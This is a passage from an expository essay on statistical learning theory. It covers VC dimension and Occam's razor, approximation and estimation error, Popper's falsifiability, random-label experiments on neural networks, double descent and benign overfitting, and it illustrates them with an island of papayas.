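H′ has the same VC dimension as H, whatever g is. On any k papayas, h′ gives the same labels as h, except that it reverses them wherever g is 1. Reversing those labels again restores the original labelling, so different labellings from H remain different in H′. H′ therefore produces exactly as many labellings of the k papayas as H does, which means the two classes shatter the same sets and have the same growth function.

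The Rademacher complexity doesn't change either. If we write verdicts as +1 and −1, relabelling multiplies h(xᵢ) by a sign that depends only on xᵢ. A fair random sign multiplied by a fixed sign is still a fair random sign, so on every sample H′ matches random signs exactly as well on average as H does.

Let H be the set of threshold rules "good if softness is at least a", and let g be 1 when the sixth decimal place of the softness is an odd digit. Each rule in H′ is a threshold that gives the opposite label to every papaya with an odd sixth decimal. Nobody would propose such rules, but H′ has VC dimension 1 and needs no more data than H. If softness is spread evenly across the island's papayas and the true rule is an ordinary threshold, every rule in H′ mislabels half of them.

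If we reverse the taste of every papaya with an odd sixth decimal, we get a second island where each rule in H′ has exactly the true risk that its counterpart in H had on the original island. A theorem that holds for every distribution and depends on the class only through its capacity therefore can't give us a reason to prefer one of these classes over the other.

### Short rules and small classes

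Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations. In 1987, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used learning theory to argue that rules that have short descriptions and fit the data will probably predict well. Part of their argument is sound. There are only about 2.1 million descriptions of at most 20 bits, so by the finite-class theorem 3,649 papayas are enough to bring every gap within 0.05.

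The calculation uses only the number of rules. The newcomer could instead write down 2.1 million rules that each take a million bits to describe, and 3,649 papayas would still be enough. Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978 and called the role of simplicity in such results "only incidental". In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this point to argue against Blumer and colleagues. According to Sterkenburg, Herrmann derived a parallel guarantee for an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which picks from small classes of rules with long descriptions.

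Simple members and small classes still often go together. There are few short descriptions, so a class that contains only rules with short descriptions has to be small. This may help to explain why preferring simple rules often works, but a class of complicated rules can be small too, so it is no justification for preferring simple ones. (Which rules count as short also depends on the language in which one describes them.)

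### Two errors that pull apart

The newcomer can't judge a class by its estimation error alone, because a class with no good predictor in it has a large approximation error. To see how the two errors change as a class grows, suppose the papayas are spread evenly over the square and taste good exactly when softness exceeds colour. Without knowing this, the newcomer divides the square into n × n equal cells, allows each cell to be labelled good or bad, and uses ERM on 10,000 papayas, labelling a cell bad if no tasted papaya fell into it.

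The diagonal cuts n of the cells in half, and either verdict is wrong on half of each. The other cells have a correct verdict, so the approximation error is n × 1/(2n²) = 1/(2n). The estimation error comes entirely from good cells that contain no tasted papaya. The table compares the expected estimation error with the limit that the finite-class theorem gives, at 95 per cent confidence, for a class of 2^(n²) rules.

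| Cells | Approximation error | Limit on estimation error | Expected estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.071 | 0.087 | Almost 0 |
| 40 × 40 | 0.0125 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.005 | Above 1 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 0.0005 | Above 1 | 0.49 |

A grid with too few cells underfits, meaning that even the best rule in its class is poor, and one with too many overfits. A newcomer who wanted the best guarantee would choose 7 × 7, where the sum of the second and third columns is smallest. The true risk there is guaranteed to be at most about 0.16 and is actually 0.07. The best choice is about 40 × 40, where the true risk is 0.013. The limit starts to rise long before the estimation error does because it has to hold for every island, including noisy ones where a few papayas per cell would not be enough to determine the right verdict.

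The theorems cover only one of the two errors. The newcomer can calculate the limit before buying any fruit, but the 1/(2n) depends on how papayas taste. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that we seem able to prove that a learner won't overfit or that it won't underfit, but not both.

### Does one error have to rise when the other falls?

Textbooks often call this a trade-off, and many present it in terms of bias and variance, which concern the squared loss. If we train the same method on many different samples and use each resulting model to make a prediction about the same papaya, bias is the distance between the average prediction and the right answer, and variance measures how much the predictions scatter around their average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance plus any noise that no model could remove.

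Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, objects that this equation is always true and so can't force a trade-off. He points out that both terms can be zero, and he calls the usual advice to have fewer parameters than data points harmful. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) provide some evidence for his view in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, where they found that both bias and variance can fall as a network gains parameters.

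Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, point out that bias and variance differ from approximation and estimation error, although some writers treat them as equivalent. Suppose the newcomer wants to predict how sweet the next papaya will be and may answer with any number. The class contains the best possible answer, the true average, so the approximation error is zero. A method that always reports half the sample average is still biased, and that bias comes from the method, not the class.

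Recht's point still applies. The true risk is by definition the sum of approximation and estimation error, and both are zero if the newcomer's friend happens to supply a single rule that is exactly right. In the table, going from one cell to 49 removes most of the approximation error and adds almost no estimation error. The lower bound from the impossibility results does show that, for any method, the worst-case estimation error grows with the VC dimension. This is a trade-off between what a learner can guarantee on all islands and what the class can express, and it implies little about a particular island.

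Instead of the textbook advice, Recht recommends collecting as much data as possible, splitting it into a training set and a test set, finding as many models as possible that fit the training set perfectly, and keeping the one with the lowest test error. The last step is itself ERM over a small class of finished models. Recht accepts that the law of large numbers may justify this step but finds "a lot of magic" in the step before it, which produces the models. The classical theory has the same gap, since it too needs somebody to supply a class that contains a good rule.

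### A reason to prefer simple classes

Sterkenburg thinks that learning theory still supports a version of Occam's razor if one applies it to classes. He calls the argument a means-ends argument, a term from formal learning theory, the branch of philosophy that asks which goals of inquiry a learner can reach with which assumptions and methods. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The learner's problem fits the framework. The cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and the aim is a low error rate.
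2. The learner already knows something about the problem and expresses it as a hypothesis class. A good method is one with a distribution-free guarantee of coming close to the best rule in that class.
3. Such a method exists only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and a lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee.
4. A class with a low VC dimension is a simple class.

The learner therefore has a reason to express prior knowledge in as simple a class as that knowledge allows.

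The third step is the fundamental theorem in its qualitative and quantitative versions, and nobody disputes it. The conclusion needs its qualification because, without it, the argument would lead us to choose a class with a single rule, which has VC dimension 0 and leaves nothing to learn. The newcomer's knowledge of fruit is a reason to choose a larger class, one large enough to contain a good rule.

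Sometimes that knowledge is too weak for the argument to be useful. Suppose the newcomer is sure only that a papaya between two good ones is also good, so that the good papayas form a region with no dents or holes. Such regions shatter any number of points on a circle, because the polygon whose corners are the chosen points contains none of the others, so the VC dimension is infinite. Switching to rectangles would reduce it to 4, but the newcomer would then be assuming something nobody on the island has told them. Sterkenburg accepts that this would seriously restrict the argument if it were the normal situation. His remedy is to use a sequence of classes with a penalty on the larger ones.

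Engineers once followed the advice. In a 2025 sequel, Sterkenburg cites the 1989 paper in which Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced convolutional networks for reading handwritten digits. Their basic design principle was to use as few free parameters as possible without limiting too much what the network could compute, partly because this lowers the VC dimension. Developers of deep networks now usually start with large, generic models and assume little about the data, so they have less basis for applying the advice.

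The fourth step is open to dispute because it depends on what "simple" means. The rules "good if sin(αx) > 0" have one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension, and many people would call sine curves simple. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, who wrote a philosophical book on learning theory in 2007, prefer to treat VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity. Vapnik wrote in 1998 that Occam's razor was "misleading", since the theory doesn't support preferring the fewest parameters. Sterkenburg replies that a class that can fit almost anything is complex in an ordinary sense, and that VC dimension, unlike the number of parameters, doesn't depend on how the rules are described.

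That seems a fair use of "simple". But under this definition, thresholds that reverse their label whenever the input's sixth decimal digit is odd form a class exactly as simple as the ordinary thresholds, so this version of Occam's razor does not help rule them out. The argument still holds if "simple" is replaced with "rigid" throughout.

### Whether the argument assumes a simple world

Several critics argue that a preference for simplicity helps only where the truth is simple, so any justification for it is circular. The philosopher John Norton argues that background facts alone justify inductive inferences, and that appeals to simplicity only stand in for such facts. He says that when scientists fit a curve to data, they rely on facts about how errors arise, on a description in which the true curves are simple, and on an ordering that tries the more likely families of curves first.

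Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues (2022) compared upper bounds on the number of cases two learners need. One learner runs ERM on a small class and a larger class together, and the other penalises rules from the larger class. The penalised learner has the better bound in a "simple world", where the data come from a rule in the small class plus noise, and plain ERM has the better bound in a "complex world", where the rule belongs to the larger class. Sterkenburg agrees that the bounds depend on how well the classes match the world, but notes that upper bounds do not determine which learner actually needs fewer cases.

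His main reply is that the guarantee for a rigid class holds for every distribution, so its proof can't have assumed a simple one. The chessboard island, with its million squares, is an example. Given enough tastings, a newcomer who uses rectangles there will find that the best one misjudges about half of the sample, and it will misjudge about half of all later papayas too. Rectangles predict badly on this island, but the newcomer can see that from the sample because the gap between the two error rates is small. A learner who wants sample errors to be trustworthy has as much reason to keep the class rigid here as on any other island.

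The reply works for the generalisation gap but not for the true risk. The true risk is low only if the class contains a good rule, and the critics are right that this depends on facts about papayas. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made the same observation in 1999, writing that the theoretical results give no guidance on how to select the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues state the principle carefully in their 2026 paper, saying that a learner needs a simple class to have a guarantee of good generalisation, where "good" means only that the gap is small. Herrmann, whose Anti-Occam algorithm had undermined the earlier argument, is a co-author.

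Norton's list also contains one fact the argument needs. The first step assumes that all the papayas, tasted and untasted, come from one distribution. This is an assumption about the world, though not an assumption that the world is simple.

### Theories that forbid much

In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper gave a different reason for valuing simplicity. He held that observations can refute a general theory but never establish it, and that a good theory rules out many possible observations. He equated a theory's simplicity with how easily it could be falsified. On this view, the claim that a law is linear is simpler than the claim that it is parabolic, because more sets of observations would refute the linear claim.

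Learning theory has a very similar idea. The claim "some straight line separates the good papayas from the bad" allows only 9,902 of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ labellings of 100 papayas. If the newcomer's sample has one of these labellings, that is some evidence for the claim. The class of all functions rules out no labelling, so it fits every sample, and fitting one is no evidence for it. If a class has VC dimension d, there is some set of d papayas that its functions can label in every possible way, so tasting those papayas could not refute the claim that one of its functions is correct.

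Popper defined the dimension of a theory as the largest number d such that no d observations can falsify it, although some d + 1 observations can. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, show that this differs from the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, whereas Popper's is one less than the size of the smallest set that it fails to shatter. Lines fail to shatter three papayas in a row, so their Popper dimension is 2, while their VC dimension is 3. Popper's dimension stays at 2 for linear rules on more measurements, because they also fail to shatter three papayas in a row.

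| Class | Popper's dimension | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Rectangles | 2 | 4 |
| Lines in the plane | 2 | 3 |
| Linear rules on a million measurements | 2 | 1,000,001 |
| "Good if sin(αx) > 0", for positive x | At most 3 | Infinite |

Corfield and colleagues find that Popper didn't apply his own definition consistently. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of 5, the number of adjustable parameters of an ellipse. But an ellipse never passes through three points on a straight line, so three observations can refute the theory and its dimension should be 2. They also fault him for calling sine curves simple, since the sine family can produce every labelling of well-chosen points. This criticism goes too far, because they write that the family can do so for every finite set of points, but it can't label the points 1, 2, 3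 and 4 good, good, bad, good. On Popper's definition, then, sine curves are easy to refute.

They also offer a more charitable reading, on which Popper was interested in a different activity, the deliberate search for counterexamples. Suppose someone claims that a linear rule on weight, height and waist size can tell men from women. After finding a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, a follower of Popper would search for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. No linear rule could classify all three people correctly, because the man lies exactly halfway between the two women. A learner who takes cases as they come would almost never meet three people so exactly aligned. Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, likewise suggests that the Popper and VC dimensions differ because a scientist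 tests a theory actively, whereas this kind of learner receives its data passively.

That reading also explains why the two ideas lead to opposite conclusions when a theory applies to a larger domain. For Popper, a theory about all papayas is bolder than the same theory about only the papayas on the diagonal of the square, because it could fail in more places. But the VC dimension of lines rises from 2 on the diagonal to 3 on the whole square, because a larger domain has more sets that a class might shatter.

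Another objection, from Buchholz and Raidl (2022) in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, is that VC dimension is a property of a class, while Popper's simplicity is a property of a single hypothesis. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Popper's own examples, such as "the law is a straight line" and "planets move in ellipses", don't specify a particular line or ellipse and so are claims about classes. Buchholz and Raidl instead find falsification in the training process. They draw on Imre Lakatos, who revised Popper's view so that scientists reject a hypothesis only when a better one replaces it. On their account, training a neural network works this way because it discards settings of the network that make more errors in favour of settings that make fewer. Lakatos's version fits ERM better than Popper's original does, since with noisy data the rule that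 ERM keeps has usually made mistakes too.

The largest difference between Popper and learning theory is in what they conclude from passed tests. Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable, and as Corfield and colleagues note, his 1934 book doesn't discuss how far to trust the predictions of a well-tested theory. Learning theory gives a numerical bound on the true risk of a rule from a rigid class, and the bound falls as the rule gets through more tastings without a mistake.

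### What is left of Hume's problem

In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies our conclusions about cases we haven't observed. Logic doesn't justify them, because nature could change its course tomorrow without contradiction. Past success doesn't either, because relying on it already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

The classical theory assumes that all cases, seen and unseen, are independent draws from one distribution. Given that assumption and a rigid class fixed in advance, a theorem lets a learner infer the error rate on unseen cases from the rate on seen ones, even if every hypothesis in the class predicts badly. Which class to use is a separate question, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single class suits every distribution.

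Ebtekar and colleagues argue that choosing a class by experience of which sorts of rule tend to work for fruit only moves the problem back. Imagine an endless population of creatures, each born with some function on the 19 numbers. Each day brings an input x, and only the creatures whose function gives x survive. After inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has been right three times. If the first generation contained all possible functions in equal shares, only one survivor in 19 will get the fourth input right, which is no better than chance. The survivors do better only if some functions were already more common than others in the first generation. The same counting applies to a learner who tries to infer from past problems what the next one will be like.

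Sterkenburg draws on philosophers such as Charles Sanders Peirce and Isaac Levi, who thought that an inquirer needs a reason to change beliefs but not a foundation for all of them. The newcomer arrives with ideas about fruit and has no particular reason to doubt them. The theory then supports the claim that if one of the rules the newcomer is prepared to consider is good, ERM will probably find one nearly as good, and if none is, the sample will probably reveal it. This doesn't meet Hume's challenge to justify the ideas themselves, but it shows how to improve on them.

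Even the conditional claim describes the method, not the particular rule it returns. With 95 per cent confidence, the newcomer knows before the first tasting that at least 19 samples in 20 would give a small gap. Afterwards there is one sample and one rule, and the gap is either small or it isn't. To conclude that it is small, the newcomer needs a further step, such as the statistician Ronald Fisher's reasoning that either the gap is small or something rare has happened, and that it is reasonable to set the rare event aside.

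## Models flexible enough to fit noise: random labels, double descent and harmless interpolation

Neural networks usually have hypothesis classes far too flexible for the classical guarantee to apply. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, most often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The arrangement of the units fixes the hypothesis class, and each setting of the weights is one hypothesis. Training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a few training cases and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them.

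### A bound of 15 on an error rate

Suppose a network has a million weights stored as 32-bit numbers, and a developer trains it on 50,000 images. The class has at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ members, so the finite-class theorem applies. The logarithm ln|H| is about 22.2 million, and the margin is

√(22,200,000/(2 × 50,000)) ≈ 15

An error rate never exceeds 1, so this bound rules out nothing. The margin falls below 1 only with 11 million images and reaches 0.05 only with 4.4 billion.

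The VC dimension, which ignores duplicate hypotheses, is also enormous for these networks, so the looseness of the union bound is not the only problem. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that a ReLU network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W × L × log W, and that some networks reach a constant times W × L × log(W/L). If the weights have unlimited precision, their construction gives a network with 23 layers and a million weights that shatters a set of 36 million inputs. About 900,000 of the weights store 40 labels each as binary digits, much as α did in the sine example. Each input selects one weight and one digit, which the later layers read off. By the shattered-set argument, no method can learn such a class from 50,000 cases with a distribution-free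 guarantee.

Those 36 million inputs are specially constructed lists of 0s and 1s. The VC dimension alone doesn't show that a network can fit arbitrary labels on photographs, because it only guarantees that some set of inputs can be shattered. Lines in the plane, for example, can shatter some sets of three papayas but not three in a row. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2m + d weights can reproduce every labelling of any m different inputs of d numbers each, photographs included. The network first reduces each input to a single number, chosen so that no two inputs share one, and these numbers put the inputs in order. It has one ReLU unit per input, and the j-th unit switches on just before the j-th input in that order. The first input activates only the first unit, so one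 can set that unit's weight to give the right label. The second input activates the first two units, so one can set the second weight to correct the first unit's error, and so on. For 50,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights.

### Training on random labels

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but SGD might never find them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same filters at every position in the image, and two plain networks with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. They trained each network on the original data and on corrupted copies:

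- labels replaced at random, either all of them or a chosen share
- pixels shuffled, with the same shuffle for every image
- pixels shuffled differently for each image
- images replaced by random noise with the same mean and variance as the originals

The networks fitted all of these with the same training settings as for the true data. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. When the researchers corrupted a growing share of the labels, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, while the test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

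The researchers also switched off the usual regularisers, which are meant to limit overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights, and random cropping shows the network a slightly different part of each image every time. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Weight decay was the only regulariser for the plain networks and for Inception without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the units' outputs during training.

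| Network | Weights | Test, true labels, regularisers on | Test, true labels, regularisers off | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 100 | 10.1 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
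| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

Without regularisers, every network still fitted the true training labels perfectly, and its test accuracy fell by at most five points. Architecture made a much larger difference. Inception's test accuracy was more than 30 points higher than that of the plain networks, though all of them reached zero training error and had similar numbers of weights.

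Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached a test accuracy of 77.8 per cent with all the regularisers and 59.8 per cent with none, while guessing gives 0.1 per cent. When trained on random labels, it fitted 95.2 per cent of the training labels without regularisers and 91.2 per cent with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

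The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit the random CIFAR10 labels. Weight decay might have restricted its hypothesis class too much to fit them, or SGD might simply not have found weights that did. In either case, weight decay raised AlexNet's test accuracy on the true labels by only about one to two points, so it can't be the main reason for that accuracy.

### What the experiment rules out

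CIFAR10 with random labels is a sample from a distribution in which each image's label is drawn at random, so a theorem that holds for every distribution must hold for this one. Suppose such a theorem bounds the generalisation gap by a number B that depends only on the hypothesis class, the training algorithm, the sample size and the images. On random labels, Inception has a training error of 0 and a test error of 0.90, so B must be at least about 0.90. Because B does not depend on the labels, it is also at least about 0.90 for the true labels, where the actual gap is 0.14.

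This covers most of the measures from earlier sections. The VC dimension depends only on the class. The Rademacher complexity on the sample depends on the class and the images, and training on random labels is close to the coin-tossing test that estimates it. For the corresponding problems with two labels, Zhang and colleagues expect this complexity to be about 1, its highest possible value. Uniform stability depends on the algorithm. The expected gap is at most β, so an algorithm with an expected gap of 0.90 on some distribution has a β of at least 0.90.

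Sterkenburg and colleagues reject the reply that SGD reaches only a small, rigid part of the class. If it did, they argue, SGD would have failed to fit the random labels, and the high error on new cases would also have shown up in training.

The argument does not apply to bounds that use the labels or the trained weights, such as the size of the weights or the margin with which the network classifies its training cases, because these can differ between the two runs. It also does not apply to guarantees that cover only some distributions, and it does not explain what makes true labels different. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) treats that as a question about the data set.

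Their smallest example has four training cases, one test case and a linear rule with six weights. Each case is a list of six numbers with a label of 1 or −1. Exactly one of the first five numbers is non-zero, and its position is different for each case, so it gives no information about the other cases. The sixth number always equals the label in the "real" data and is always 0 in the "random" data. Gradient descent starting from zero weights fits both training sets perfectly. On the random data it gives a weight of 1 to each of the four positions that are non-zero in training, and predicts 0 for the test case, whose label is −1. On the real data it gives 0.2 to each of those positions and 0.8 to the sixth, and predicts −0.8.

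The weights learned from the random data would also fit the real training data without error, so ERM alone doesn't favour the better rule. Gradient descent finds the better rule because all four cases push the shared weight in the same direction, while each private weight is pushed by only one case. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that gradient descent generalises on large networks when many training cases push the weights the same way. Whether they do depends on the labels as well as the images, so the random-label experiment doesn't contradict this argument.

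### A floor under the gap

Noisy data lead to a similar conclusion without any experiment. Suppose the best possible rule errs with probability q. If a learner fits the training data perfectly, its empirical risk is 0, and its true risk is at least q because no rule does better. So

L(hₛ) − Lₛ(hₛ) ≥ q

at every sample size. On the island where one papaya in ten tastes the opposite of what its position suggests, any rule that fits all the tasted papayas has a gap of at least 0.1, even after a billion tastings. Uniform convergence would require the gap to shrink towards 0. If a learner goes on fitting noisy data perfectly however many cases it gets, then its class cannot have uniform convergence.

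Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that gap bounds for such learners are vacuous, which is too strong if a vacuous bound is one that rules nothing out. A bound of 0.12 on the island would be valid and useful, since it would guarantee a rule within two points of the best possible. But no proof that relies on the gap vanishing with more data could give this bound. The floor also matters little when q is close to 0, as it may be for clearly labelled photographs.

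A rule can have a large gap and still make the best possible predictions, as did the earlier rule that repeated the recorded verdicts and followed the true inner square everywhere else. The question is whether practical methods ever come close to such a rule, or whether fitting the noise usually makes their other predictions worse.

### The second descent

Textbooks draw test error as a U-shaped curve as models go from underfitting to overfitting. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to classes large enough to fit the training data perfectly. They trained a linear rule on N random features of 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Each feature is a fixed random wave applied to the pixels, so N is the number of adjustable weights. When several weight vectors fitted the data equally well, they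 chose the shortest.

Up to N = 10,000, the test error followed the U-shaped curve. At N = 10,000, where the rule could only just fit every training digit, it was useless for classification. Beyond this point, which they call the interpolation threshold, the error fell again and eventually dropped below the lowest point of the U. They named this shape double descent. It also appeared when they trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The error peaked at about 40,000 weights, one for each of the ten outputs on each digit.

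A simpler problem shows why the peak occurs where it does. Suppose the newcomer tries to predict sweetness from p measurements of 100 papayas. The measurements are independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1. Sweetness is pure noise with variance 1, unrelated to any of them, so the best prediction is always the average. Fitting the noise adds an expected squared error of p/(99 − p) when p is below 99. When p is above 101 and the newcomer chooses the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, it adds 100/(p − 101).

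| Measurements p | Error added by fitting noise | Effective parameters on new papayas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 102 |
| 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 110 | 11.1 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

With 100 measurements, exactly one set of weights fits the 100 papayas. Some combination of the measurements hardly varies among those papayas, so the weights must be huge to reproduce the noise with it, and the predictions for other papayas are far off. With 10,000 measurements, infinitely many sets of weights fit, and the smallest of them are tiny. This example has no pattern to capture. On real data, each new feature also helps to capture the pattern, which is why the error falls at the start of the curve. The last column of the table is explained below.

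Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent in the same way. A larger class contains more rules that fit the data, so the smallest weights that fit are smaller and give a smoother rule. When they fitted ten points, the length of the weights on their scale was about 695 with 40 random ReLU features and about 159 with 4,000. The explanation requires small weights to suit the problem, and the length of the weights is an imperfect guide to how well a rule predicts new data. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a similar linear method and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the length of the weights from 220 to 390.

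*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work on the peak going back to 1989. Researchers later found the same shape in deep networks, both as the network grows and as training continues. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) notes that the shape becomes more pronounced with more label noise, and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports it in models that generate images. Belkin and colleagues explain that practitioners had seldom noticed the peak because it is narrow and because regularisation or stopping the training early flattens it.

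### Counting parameters differently

Belkin and colleagues measured capacity by the number of parameters, which the sine rules and the thousand-parameter thresholds showed to be a poor measure. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that the second descent in the experiments without neural networks comes from a change in what the horizontal axis counts.

The clearest case is decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves by a series of yes-or-no questions. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in one tree. A tree can't have more leaves than training cases, so once the tree could grow no further, they added more trees and averaged their predictions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, the error fell and then rose or levelled off as the leaves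 increased. With the number of leaves per tree fixed, adding trees only lowered the error. The peak appeared where Belkin and colleagues had switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved the peak or removed it.

In linear regression this change happens automatically. With m cases and more than m features, the smallest-weight solution is identical to an ordinary regression on m new features, each a combination of the original ones. The number of fitted weights therefore stops growing at m, and adding raw features only improves the m combinations. By controlling the number of fitted weights and the number of raw features separately, Curth and colleagues could produce several peaks in one curve, or a peak in a model that never fits its training data perfectly.

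They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁y₁ + … + sₘyₘ, where the weights s depend on the new input. The effective number is m times the average of s₁² + … + sₘ² over new inputs. For a vote among the k nearest papayas, each weight is 1/k, so the effective number is m/k. In the table above, it is 11 with 10 measurements, rises to infinity, then returns to 11 with 1,000 measurements. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the second descent became part of the U-shaped curve.

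This is a good reason not to take the raw parameter count as the capacity of these models, but it doesn't restore the classical guarantee. If the noise in the labels has the same variance everywhere and the weights s do not depend on the labels, the effective number is proportional to the variance of the predictions, so part of the return to a U-shaped curve follows from the definition. The effective number also depends on the particular rule the learner ends up with, whereas the VC dimension is a property of the class, and no uniform convergence theorem comes with the effective number. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks.

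*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes double descent largely to the variance, which can rise to a peak and then fall, and adds that double descent doesn't mean a larger model is always better.

### Hiding noise in many weak directions

In the pure-noise example, a learner with 10,000 measurements fits every papaya exactly with almost no increase in prediction error, but there was nothing to learn. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the smallest-weight solution can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule.

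Suppose sweetness depends on softness, which has variance 1, plus noise of variance σ². The newcomer also records 100,000 faint chemical traces, each with a variance of 0.0001 and no connection to sweetness, and tastes 1,000 papayas. The smallest weights that fit all 1,000 recorded values reproduce the noise exactly. We can estimate the damage in three parts:

1. The traces of any two papayas are almost unrelated, so they act as a fingerprint. The solution uses each papaya's fingerprint to store the part of its sweetness that softness doesn't explain. A new papaya's fingerprint overlaps slightly with all 1,000 stored ones, but with random signs, so the stored errors mostly cancel. What remains adds about 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 times σ².
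2. The weight on softness comes from 1,000 noisy papayas, which adds another 0.001 times σ².
3. The fingerprints also absorb a little of the effect of softness, so its weight comes out about 1 per cent too small. The squared error from this is about 0.0001 times the squared effect of softness.

The total is about 1 per cent above the error of the best rule, although the training error is 0. This result depends on the number and variance of the traces. With only 2,000 traces and the same total variance, the fingerprints overlap so much that the stored noise adds about as much error as the noise itself. With 100,000 traces that each vary as much as softness, the fingerprints can account for everything, and the weight on softness is about 1 per cent of its true value.

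The general theorem has the same structure. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along its principal directions, meaning the uncorrelated combinations of measurements, ordered from the most variable to the least. After setting aside the k strongest directions, the effective number of those that remain is

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

This equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. Let k be the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times m times the largest of them. Then, up to constant factors, fitting the noise adds σ²(k/m + m/Rₖ) to the expected error. If no k well below m qualifies, fitting the noise adds at least a constant share of σ². In the example, k is 1 and Rₖ is 100,000, which gives 0.011σ². Learning the pattern also requires the sum of all the variances divided by the largest one to be small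 compared with m. In the example, this ratio is 11 and m is 1,000 papayas.

For interpolation to be harmless, there must be few strong directions and far more weak ones than cases, and the weak ones must not be too strong in total. If the number of equally strong directions equals the number of cases, the extra error never vanishes, and the double descent curve is at its peak. The conditions are very restrictive when there are infinitely many directions whose variances don't change as the sample grows. Variances that fall like 1/k² fall too fast, and those that fall like 1/k have an infinite sum. Among the sequences 1/(k^α × (ln(k + 1))^β), only those with α = 1 and β above 1 qualify. Bartlett and colleagues regard a finite number of directions that grows faster than the sample as the more typical case.

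Their theorem also assumes that the data are made of independent components. This assumption fails even for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights. Bartlett and colleagues call extending the result to deep networks an important open problem.

### How harmless it is in networks

Deep networks that fit noisy labels often lose a moderate amount of accuracy. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls overfitting benign if the error approaches the best possible, catastrophic if the predictions become useless, and tempered if the result is in between. The nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 is tempered, since it errs 18 per cent of the time on the island where the best rule errs 10 per cent. The study puts many deep networks used in practice in the tempered group.

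*Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports an experiment that flipped between 10 and 60 per cent of the CIFAR10 labels at random and trained a standard network for 200 passes through the data. Accuracy on held-out images rose, then fell as the network went on to fit all the labels, so in this case the old advice to stop before fitting the noise was right.

Theory suggests that the harm from overfitting depends on the input dimension, meaning the number of measurements per case. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves for a simple distribution that overfitting in two-layer networks goes from tempered to benign as this dimension grows. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all proofs of benign overfitting in networks require the dimension to be much larger than the number of cases, which is often unrealistic.

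### Unmet premises, or a theory past its use

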